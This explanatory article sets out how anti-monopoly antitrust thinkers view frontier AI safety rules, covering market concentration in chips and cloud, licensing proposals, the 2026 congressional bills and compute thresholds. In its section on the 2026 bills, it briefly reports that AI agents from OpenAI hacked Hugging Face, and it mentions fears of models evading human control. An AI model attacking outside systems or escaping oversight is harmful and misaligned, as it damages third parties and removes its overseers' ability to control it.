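# Neo-Brandeisian antitrust views of frontier AI safety regulation

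## The anti-monopoly school and the AI supply chain

The Neo-Brandeisian school, or anti-monopoly school, is a movement of American lawyers, officials and campaigners who regard concentrated private power as a harm in itself and want law to shape markets so that such power does not build up. It is named after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939. Since 2023 its members have had to take a position on how governments should make frontier AI safe. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and an AI lab is a company that develops such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments and labs have proposed permits for the most powerful models, legal duties that apply above a certain amount of training computation, and agreements among labs to slow down. Any of these measures might reduce the danger from a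 model, but the school's members worry that they might also protect the companies that already lead the market. Their concern comes from a fifty-year-old argument about what antitrust law is for.

### The consumer-welfare standard and the break with it

The school's founding text is Lina Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she published in the *Yale Law Journal* while a law student. Khan recounts that through the 1960s American courts followed economic structuralism, the view that a market with a few large firms will probably be less competitive than one with many smaller firms. A few large firms can quietly coordinate prices, keep newcomers out, and drive hard bargains with customers, suppliers and workers. Courts therefore blocked mergers because of the market structure they would produce, even when the merging firms operated at different stages of one supply chain. A shoe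 manufacturer that bought shoe shops, for instance, would have a reason to disadvantage competing retailers.

The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers mostly at the University of Chicago, rejected this view in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that a market's structure reflects what efficient production requires, and that the threat of new entrants disciplines even a dominant firm. Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), whose title Khan's article echoes, argued that the only legitimate goal of antitrust is to maximise "consumer welfare". The Supreme Court took up the phrase in *Reiter v. Sonotone* in 1979. The government's 1968 merger guidelines had aimed to preserve competitive market structures, but the 1982 version focused on whether a merger would let firms hold prices above the competitive level. Under this consumer-welfare standard, someone who alleges an antitrust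 injury generally has to show that prices rose or output fell.

Bork's phrase "consumer welfare" has long caused confusion because he used it to mean the total wealth of society, which the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) says he "misnamed". If a monopolist raises its price and customers keep buying, the extra money they pay goes to the owners. Bork counted the owners as consumers too, so the transfer did no harm by his definition. Courts and agencies did not adopt that definition, and in practice they look at what buyers pay.

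Khan objected that a price test cannot detect the kind of power Amazon had acquired. Amazon had spent years selling cheaply and earning little, which looks like healthy competition under the standard. But because investors rewarded growth, selling below cost to gain dominance was rational, although legal doctrine treated it as irrational and therefore implausible. Amazon also ran the marketplace and much of the infrastructure its rivals depended on, and could use what it learned about them to compete against them. Khan wanted enforcers to examine such conflicts of interest directly. She proposed two remedies. The first was to restore the older rules on below-cost pricing and on integration across business lines. The second was to accept that some platforms will stay dominant and require them, like common carriers, to serve all customers on equal terms. Both remedies recur in the school's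 proposals for AI.

Khan acknowledges that the standard covers more than price. She notes that the 2010 merger guidelines recognised harm to quality, variety and innovation, and that by some measures the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had alleged harm to innovation in about a third of its merger cases over a decade. Her complaint was that such concerns seldom drive a case. Free-market critics reject her diagnosis altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* argues that Amazon's prices benefit consumers and that its integration benefits both consumers and sellers. Much of the disagreement is about when to intervene. Khan would act on a dangerous structure before the damage appears in prices, while her critics fear that enforcers who do so will break up arrangements that work.

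The programme also has a political half, which may matter more for AI. In *The New Brandeis Movement*, Khan traces the school to James Madison's constitutional thought and describes its aim as a democratic distribution of power and opportunity. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, writes in *The Right to Live, and Not Merely to Exist* (2018), the opening of his book *The Curse of Bigness*, that Brandeis thought the question of economic concentration could not be separated from the nature of democracy. On this view, a company can be too powerful even if its products are cheap and good.

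### The people and institutions

The school's main organisation is the Open Markets Institute, a non-profit in Washington and Brussels. Its founder, Barry Lynn, is a former journalist who spent years arguing publicly against corporate monopoly at the think tank New America. *Inside the new anti-trust battle against Google* (2017) describes how he and his team, including Khan, left and set up on their own. Khan credits Lynn with introducing her to the subject.

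Four years later, President Biden brought the movement into government. He made Khan chair of the FTC, a post she held until January 2025, and brought Wu onto the National Economic Council. Jonathan Kanter took over the antitrust division of the Justice Department, which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the FTC. In Project Syndicate's *Biden's Antitrust Revolutionaries*, the law professor Eric Posner described a contest between the field's technocrats and a rising movement. Two critics, Auer and Radic, call the result arguably one of the fastest policy swings in antitrust history in *The Legacy of Neo-Brandeisianism*. The FTC, however, acts by a vote of its commissioners and within its statutes, so a document from Khan's FTC is weaker evidence of what the school believes than an article under her own name.

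The fullest academic statement of the anti-monopoly view of AI is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt. The paper uses "antimonopoly" for any policy that addresses the economic, political or social drawbacks of monopoly, with antitrust as one tool among several. Narechania and Sitaraman criticize the debate on regulating AI for having mostly ignored who owns what, and they respond with a map of the industry.

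### The four layers of the supply chain

The map has four layers. The bottom layer is chips, the processors that carry out the calculations. The second is cloud computing, warehouses of chips, storage and network equipment that customers rent over the internet. The third is models, together with the data that developers train them on and the channels through which outsiders reach them. The top layer is applications, the products that people use. A question typed into ChatGPT passes through all four. ChatGPT is the application, and a GPT model produces the answer. In Narechania and Sitaraman's account, that model ran on Microsoft's cloud, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

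Nvidia leads in AI chips by a wide margin. Between April and June 2026 it accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped, against 25.4% for Google, 4.6% for Amazon, 4.1% for AMD and 3.2% for Huawei, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. These figures are rough, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only those five designers and most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) gave Nvidia a higher share, 90%, but only of graphics processing units (GPUs), which excludes Google's custom chips. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and supplies its rivals, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that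 print the smallest circuits.

Three companies hold most of the cloud layer. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of a $167.7 billion market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a combined 61%, according to Synergy Research Group's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 63% a year earlier, so it fell slightly while the market grew by more than half.

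Ownership of the hardware, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The two series cover different companies and dates, and one measures revenue from renting computers while the other measures possession of AI chips. Whether concentration in AI computing is rising or falling therefore depends on which series is used.

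Narechania and Sitaraman give three reasons why the cloud market tends towards a few sellers. First, data centres cost a great deal. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud arm expected to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. Second, customers find it hard to leave, since they would have to retrain staff and rebuild software, and some providers charge a fee for taking data out. Third, developers prefer to write for the cloud that already has the most users, which attracts more users.

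The two scholars expected many fields to support only one or a few models, because training is expensive and a model with many users gathers data that improves it further. That forecast now looks too strong for language models. By late 2025 even Google's own cloud catalogue offered models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. The same fact supports their argument that freely downloadable models would not break the oligopoly lower in the supply chain, since a company that wants to run such a model at scale still needs chips and a data centre.

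All three big cloud providers now operate in every layer:

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Tensor processing units | Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini assistant |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Kiro and Quick agents |
| Microsoft | In-house designs | Azure | Investment in OpenAI | Office, Bing |

Other companies are moving the same way. Nvidia has offered a cloud service. SpaceX, which owns the lab formerly called xAI, began selling cloud services in 2026 and already has about 3% of the market. Anthropic has 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), though Synergy attributes this to its platform business, which is different from owning data centres. Anthropic was also planning its own chips by August 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has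 friends and foes closing in*.

This overlap creates the same problem Khan described at Amazon. A start-up that builds an AI product often rents computing, or a model, from a company that sells a competing product. The supplier can give its own product better terms, or copy the start-up's. That worry motivated the FTC's inquiry into deals between cloud providers and labs, and later proposals to separate the two businesses. Integration also has advantages, because engineers can tailor a chip to the work it will do. Narechania and Sitaraman concede this and say it is uncertain whether the benefits outweigh the harms. They add that a provider's technical arguments for integration are hard to distinguish from its financial ones.

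### How a safety rule can protect incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A safety rule can benefit leading labs in two ways, neither of which requires bad faith.

First, a rule that applies equally to every company can still reduce competition, because the cost of complying is harder for small companies to bear. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, documents and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. For a company that takes in $50 million, it is 40%, and investors may decide the company isn't worth funding.

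Whether economists call a fixed compliance cost a barrier to entry depends on which side they take in an older debate between the Chicago school and structuralists. Khan cites the Chicago economist George Stigler, who defined a barrier as a cost that newcomers must bear and existing firms do not. By that test, a cost imposed equally on all firms is not a barrier, unless the rule exempts existing models. Chicago writers also refused to count advantages of scale as barriers, but structuralists do count them, and a fixed compliance cost works the same way. The cost argument, which opponents of all regulation often use, therefore fits better with the anti-monopoly school's economics than with Chicago's.

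The second way is through influence over the content of the rule. Someone has to decide what counts as a dangerous capability, which test detects it and what score is good enough. Most of the people who know these questions best work at the leading labs, and an agency without its own experts will rely on them. The labs may then sincerely recommend the procedures they already follow. A rival with a different method has to adopt those procedures or defend its own to officials who learned the subject from its competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that large AI companies gain outsized political influence as their wealth grows, and that a policy of waiting gives them time to entrench it.

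The difference matters when legislators try to fix a rule. An exemption for small developers addresses much of the cost problem but not the influence problem. To address that, an agency needs its own staff and the power to demand information. Both arguments are also easy to take too far. They explain who may gain from a rule but not whether it prevents accidents, and a lab can profit from a regulation that the public needs anyway.

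### Dispersing power or leaving the market alone

Libertarians accept most of this and conclude that governments should not regulate. They argue that if rules shelter incumbents, having few rules protects newcomers best. They also rely on the Chicago school's premise that market power is fleeting, so a bad company will soon lose its customers.

The school denies that a newcomer can readily enter a business in which one of the leaders spends $200 billion in a year. It also denies that an unregulated market is possible. Vaheesan, a lawyer at the Open Markets Institute, argues that a market economy requires extensive state action, so antitrust is political however officials run it. Lawmakers who decline to write rules for AI leave older choices in force, including the narrow reading of antitrust that courts adopted after 1979. The Open Markets Institute therefore attacked the Trump administration's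 deregulatory stance in 2025, arguing that oligopoly damages innovation far more than regulation does and that AI companies should obey existing competition, labour, privacy and copyright laws.

The school wants regulation that spreads power out. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance, because antitrust suits take years, settle one dispute at a time and rely on doctrines that courts have narrowed. Their proposals include structural separation, which forbids a firm that controls one layer from owning businesses in another; nondiscrimination rules, which require a supplier to serve rivals on equal terms; and government-provided computing capacity. The Open Markets Institute emphasizes enforcement more, above all merger control, but it too would regulate the cloud as a public utility. Its *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* cites the regulation of railways,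 telecommunications and utilities as models.

A libertarian could fairly reply that an agency policing fair access to the cloud would depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for information, much as a safety agency depends on the labs. Narechania and Sitaraman want a regulator with technical expertise and the power to collect information, which partly addresses the objection. Structural separation addresses more of it, because an outsider can check who owns a company far more easily than whether its prices are fair.

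The harder problem is that none of the tools Narechania and Sitaraman list would tell a government whether a particular model is dangerous, and an industry with many suppliers could still release a dangerous one. They do argue that concentration creates dangers of its own. Where only one or two models serve a purpose, a flaw in one spreads to every application that relies on it, and a fault at one cloud provider can stop dozens of services at once. More suppliers would help with those dangers, but the article covers only market concentration and its harms.

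## The 2023 proposal to license frontier models

Licensing raises the school's worry about incumbents more directly than any other safety proposal. A licensing rule requires a company to get a government permit before developing or releasing a model, so whoever sets the permit's conditions also influences who may compete. In 2023, the head of OpenAI, two senators and a group of researchers each proposed a version of such a rule.

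### Who would have needed a licence, and from whom

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known case for licensing on 16 May 2023, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on how governments might approve frontier models, he said OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment, and he pointed to the licensing requirements common in other high-risk fields.

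Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime. He wanted to make developers guarantee the security of their models before deploying them and to stop them from giving away models above a certain size and capability. RAND does not sell AI models, so his support is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors.

That September, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, published a framework for a bill. In the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would issue the licences. Companies would have to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment,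 data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

Blumenthal and Hawley anticipated the capture argument. They wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, and people harmed by a model could still sue its developer even if the developer held a licence. But their text has no exemption for small companies. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a database entry based on the text as it stood a year later, lists the proposal as not enacted.

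*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest argument for a licence. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note on the first page, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. They were concerned about models that might evade human control, cause catastrophe through cyberattacks or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that ordinary regulation would struggle with such models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly.

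The group treated a licence as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards. Governments could start by encouraging voluntary certification, though the group thought this would probably not be enough. They could then give a supervisory authority the power to investigate companies, publicise violations and impose fines. Unlike a fine, which is imposed after a violation, a licence requirement can prevent an unsafe release.

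To release a frontier model widely, a developer would have to show that it met the standards. It would test the model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, match the safeguards to the risk found, and keep watching for new risks after release. Anderljung and colleagues thought a second licence, for development, might be needed because someone can steal or leak a model before its release, and labs use new models internally for some time before releasing them. This licence could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

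The paper did not say which agency should grant either licence. It also did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, because the burden might be disproportionate to the risk. It warned that an agency without enough expertise would be open to capture, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the agency is expert. It suggested defences including independent advice, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs with companies they had supervised. It also suggested government subsidies for small developers.

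Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal would have covered a model already on sale, while Anderljung and colleagues were writing about models that might come next, so critics of "licensing" in 2023 could have had quite different rules in mind. The difference grows with time, because many companies now have models better than GPT-4, some of them free to download. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover far more developers today than in 2023.

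The proposal also lacked much of the detail. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A year later, *Certified Safe* found that no earlier work had set out a detailed approval scheme and assessed whether it would be feasible and effective.

### What the school wrote in 2023

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, published *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* in the *New York Times* thirteen days before Altman testified. Khan (2023) argued that the priority should be enforcing existing laws. She did not mention licensing, so she neither opposed it nor questioned its supporters' motives, and she could not have been answering proposals that came later.

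Khan began with the social media companies of the 2000s, which offered free services, paid for them by collecting personal data, and bought or shut out the firms that threatened them. She thought government policy had allowed this and could prevent a repeat. A few companies already controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups needed, and they could use that control to favour some customers and exclude others. She believed the FTC had jurisdiction over monopolization, mergers, collusion and unfair methods of competition in AI.

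Besides threats to competition, she warned of fraud, since a chatbot can write convincing scam emails quickly and cheaply, and of discrimination by systems trained on biased data. She said the FTC would look at the companies that supply the tools for fraud as well as at the scammers. This is a form of safety regulation in which the agency acts against companies that break the law, whereas licensing requires companies to get permission beforehand.

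Free-market critics thought Khan's essay did not live up to its title. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* (2023), published by Truth on the Market, found no "here's how" in it beyond a call for enforcers to be vigilant. The criticism is partly fair. Khan identified what the statutes target but proposed no test, standard or procedure for a dangerous model. She did offer two precedents. IBM began selling software separately from its computers under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, which helped create an independent software industry, and the government made AT&T open its patents to other firms.

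Those precedents support her case on innovation more than on safety. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, cites a study that found the breakup of AT&T raised telecommunications patenting by 19% between 1981 and 1990. Neither precedent shows that a more open market makes dangerous products safer. Bove also recalls that the government's case against IBM lasted thirteen years and involved nearly a thousand witnesses. IBM changed its business under pressure, so enforcement can have an effect before a verdict, but such a long process is poorly suited to deciding whether a lab should release a model next month.

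The Open Markets Institute entered the debate in November 2023 with *AI in the Public Interest*, a report by Lynn, von Thun and Montoya. In its summary of the report, the institute lists the harms it wants governments to address, including misinformation, the decline of journalism, lost income for writers and artists, the exploitation of workers and consumers, abuse of smaller businesses, and surveillance advertising. The closest it comes to catastrophic risk is a warning that extreme concentration threatens resilience and security. The list does not mention the weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

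In the summary, the institute argued for different priorities and did not object to licensing models. Because regulators have limited resources, it wanted them to put threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions first. It also wanted governments to use existing laws where possible and to create new laws and agencies only "where strictly necessary". A new licensing agency would have to pass that test. Someone who thinks frontier models could cause a catastrophe that no existing agency can prevent could accept the institute's rule and still conclude that the new agency is necessary.

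The institute supported strict regulation. It asked governments to block mergers and partnerships that extend the largest companies' control over AI, to enforce copyright, to forbid discrimination by dominant platforms, and to separate cloud computing from those platforms and regulate it as a public utility. Other campaigners took up these proposals within weeks. Tech Oversight (2023), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published a letter to the White House's National Economic Council, citing the report and asking the administration to explore structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and public options.

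The Open Markets Institute kept to this position the following year, when Senate leaders published a plan for AI legislation. In *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, it called antimonopoly law the most effective way to protect democracy from the companies that control AI, a claim that does not cover the danger from a particular model.

### Critics who objected to the licence itself

The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity opposed licensing outright. In *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, published days after the hearing, it called the idea Altman's "regulatory moat", a barrier that keeps competitors away from a company's business. It predicted that a licence would slow innovation, burden competitors with compliance costs and help China catch up. The moat criticism resembles the anti-monopoly argument about incumbents, but the group did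 not want the government to restructure the industry instead.

Altman's later conduct gave the charge some support. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how companies that called themselves pro-regulation in 2023 dropped that position once Washington turned against regulation. Altman told the Senate that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later he was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. AI Now is a research group with ties to the anti-monopoly movement, and Lynn, von Thun and Montoya thank its co-director, Amba Kak, in their report.

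The reversal is good evidence that Altman's support was conditional, but weaker evidence that he wanted regulation to keep out rivals. A company that expected safety rules to do that would have a reason to support them, so opposing one fits better with wanting to avoid the burden. He may also have thought that particular provision was badly designed. Matheny's case for a licence doesn't depend on Altman's motives.

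Two other critics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubted that licensing could work. They argued in 2023 that as training becomes cheaper, more people can build a model of any given ability, and a permit system fails if a few of them ignore it. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry further.

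Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had given Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their ideas and replied to the paper at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power. If advanced models are as powerful as their regulators fear, he reasoned, the few companies with full access to them will gain that power over everyone else. Howard's worry about private power is close to Khan's, but his remedy is to keep models open to the public. The anti-monopoly school pays more attention than he does to the chips and data centres that even a free model needs.

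Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in an essay for Brookings, the Washington think tank, that letting AI companies make their own rules would repeat the mistake governments had made with online platforms. Khan drew the same lesson from that history, but Wheeler disagreed with her about the remedy. He wanted an agency with AI at the centre of its mandate, because he thought adding AI to an existing agency's duties would not give it enough focus. He also wanted that agency to avoid detailed, industrial-era rules, which would fall behind the technology.

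### What a $10 million licence would cost

The moat argument is that a licence, like the fixed compliance costs discussed earlier, would take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. If a licence cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 20% from one earning $50 million.

The result depends heavily on how legislators design the rule. The table adds a company just above a $500 million exemption threshold and compares the flat cost with one proportional to revenue. All figures are illustrative.

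| Annual revenue | Flat cost | Flat cost, with an exemption below $500 million | Cost set at 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million (0.02%) | $10 million (0.02%) | $50 million |
| $600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $10 million (1.7%) | $600,000 |
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | Nothing | $50,000 |

An exemption removes the problem for the smallest company, but a growing company that crosses the threshold suddenly owes $10 million. Scaling the cost to company size avoids that jump. This is easy with a fee but harder with safety work, because thoroughly testing a dangerous model costs about the same whoever built it. Subsidies of the kind Anderljung and colleagues suggested would shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

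It may also make more sense to compare the cost of a licence with the cost of training than with revenue, because a start-up pays to train a frontier model with investors' money, often long before it has much revenue. If the training run costs $1 billion, a $10 million licence adds 1%, and the price of computing is a far greater obstacle. This comparison helps the anti-monopoly case by drawing attention to who controls the computing, but it weakens the claim that the cost of a licence would do much to protect incumbents at the frontier. That claim is stronger if the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, because the rule then applies to developers with much smaller budgets.

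However, the calculation understates the cost of licensing because it leaves out delay. Suppose the small company spends $5 million a month on salaries and computing and waits six months for a decision. The wait costs it $30 million, three times the yearly cost of compliance. A large company has other products to sell in the meantime. A reporting requirement would not cause this delay, since a company that only has to file reports can release its model while officials read them.

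Finally, the calculation leaves out any harm the licence prevents. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, mostly to people outside the company, and the licence conditions cut its yearly probability from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year, twice the cost of compliance. The saving is the same whether the developer earns $50 billion or $50 million, because the damage depends on the model. If small companies can build dangerous models, exempting them could therefore help competition but reduce safety.

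The weak point in this defence is the estimate that the licence would reduce the risk by two percentage points. If the tests are poor, the licence may cost $10 million and prevent very little.

### The comparison with drugs, banks and power plants

Supporters of licensing reply that governments already require permits for dangerous activities, even when the permits favour established companies. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, along with two American rules that apply before anything reaches the market: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

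Reduced competition alone is not a sufficient reason to reject licensing. Few people would give up testing medicines or licensing nuclear plants to have more drug and power companies. But these examples do not show that licensing would work for AI. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has an enormous range of uses, and supporters of licensing argue partly that its dangerous abilities may surprise its developers. Rules written too early could also lock in today's methods, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged.

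The anti-monopoly school is poorly placed to reject permits on principle. It models AI policy partly on the regulation of utilities and telecommunications, industries in which governments have long combined permission to operate with duties to the public. Narechania and Sitaraman's anti-monopoly approach also has room for licences. They mention licensing users at the cloud or model layer, which would apply to the customers of a cloud provider or model developer. This differs from requiring a lab to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

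### Whether the 2026 federal bills contain a licence

Congress took up frontier safety again in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June, and pressure grew later that summer after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's main duties would apply to developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes such as cyberattacks.

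Every six months, an independent auditor with full access to the company's records, staff and systems would check whether the company was following the plan. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to disclose the risks it had assessed, the results and its response, but it would not have to wait for approval.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the bill's licences are for auditors. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

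That power resembles revoking a licence, except that the company never had to obtain one. Under licensing, a developer has to wait for government approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it proceed until the government intervened, which would require the government to notice the danger in time. The revenue threshold solves most of the cost problem in the $10 million example. The influence problem remains, because the draft has developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. However, government control over auditors' licences also gives them a reason to be strict.

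According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November committee hearing and said a combined bill could be ready for a House vote in December. The draft would override state laws on how developers build models, for three years. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

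The Senate talks considered stronger controls on model releases. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune said guardrails on frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Officials could also seek to block the release of a model they considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This draft, too, would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

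President Trump suggested he would not sign such a bill because he considered existing authorities adequate. Khan had also cited existing law in 2023, but as a reason for the FTC to act. She later supported mandatory testing.

Some groups that campaign against corporate power wanted Congress to go further. On 16 September, Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action joined AI safety organisations in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules, but they did not ask for a licensing requirement.

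The power to block a release that the Senate negotiators proposed is the closest equivalent to a deployment licence in either set of proposals. It is weaker than the licence proposed in 2023, because a developer could release a model unless officials intervened. It would also come too late to prevent an accident inside a lab, the kind of danger that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider a licence for development. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development could be used against that danger, but only once it was imminent.

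## Compute thresholds in executive orders and state laws

Any law on frontier models must specify which models it covers. American governments have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed all set the threshold at a total of 10^26 arithmetic operations over the whole of a model's training.

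A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody can measure a model's dangerousness that way. Supporters also expected the threshold to spare small firms. In a January 2024 article, Anderljung and colleagues predicted that a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, so a rule aimed at such models would fall on a handful of rich companies and place little or no burden on anyone else. They conceded again that the burden might concentrate the market at the top, and they added antitrust action against companies with too much market power to their earlier idea of subsidies. They treated antitrust as a supplement, whereas the anti-monopoly school would start with it.

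### What it costs to reach the line

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is 90% of the threshold.

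The cost of the run depends on the chips' speed and rental price. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, reaches 40% of that in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour. The run then takes 62.5 million chip-hours and costs about $156 million. A cluster of 25,000 chips would finish it in about 104 days. The run would cost $125 million at $2 an hour and $250 million at $4. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which lowers the cost. Failed experiments, data and salaries add to it.

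| Illustrative model | Operations | Computing cost at $2.50 an hour | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | $156 million | No |
| The same, plus 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | $191 million | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^26 | $313 million | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, but only 50 billion active for each token; 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 | $8 million | No |

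Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, counts towards the total under all three state laws, so a developer just below the threshold can cross it after the main training run ends. But many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. Such a model can have a trillion parameters and still stay far below the threshold.

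At these prices, a company that reaches 10^26 operations has spent about $174 million on a single model, so a small company is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. This resolves much of the earlier concern about fixed compliance costs, at least for now. But the threshold treats Google the same as a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet. The later state laws added a revenue test that separates the two.

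### Biden's order and California's first bill

Biden's order, signed in October 2023, required developers of models above the compute threshold to tell the federal government what training they were doing or planning, how they would prevent theft of the model, what their tests for dangerous capabilities had found, and whether they followed the relevant technical standards. The order set no penalty of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed the order but noted that it was unclear whether officials could act if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

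Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, went much further in 2024 with his bill SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Wiener told legislators at a hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, that no such model existed yet as far as anyone knew, and that the $100 million figure would rise with inflation. At $2.50 a chip-hour, 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so the cost condition would exclude nobody who met the compute threshold. It would have started to protect smaller developers once the price fell below about $1.44 a chip-hour.

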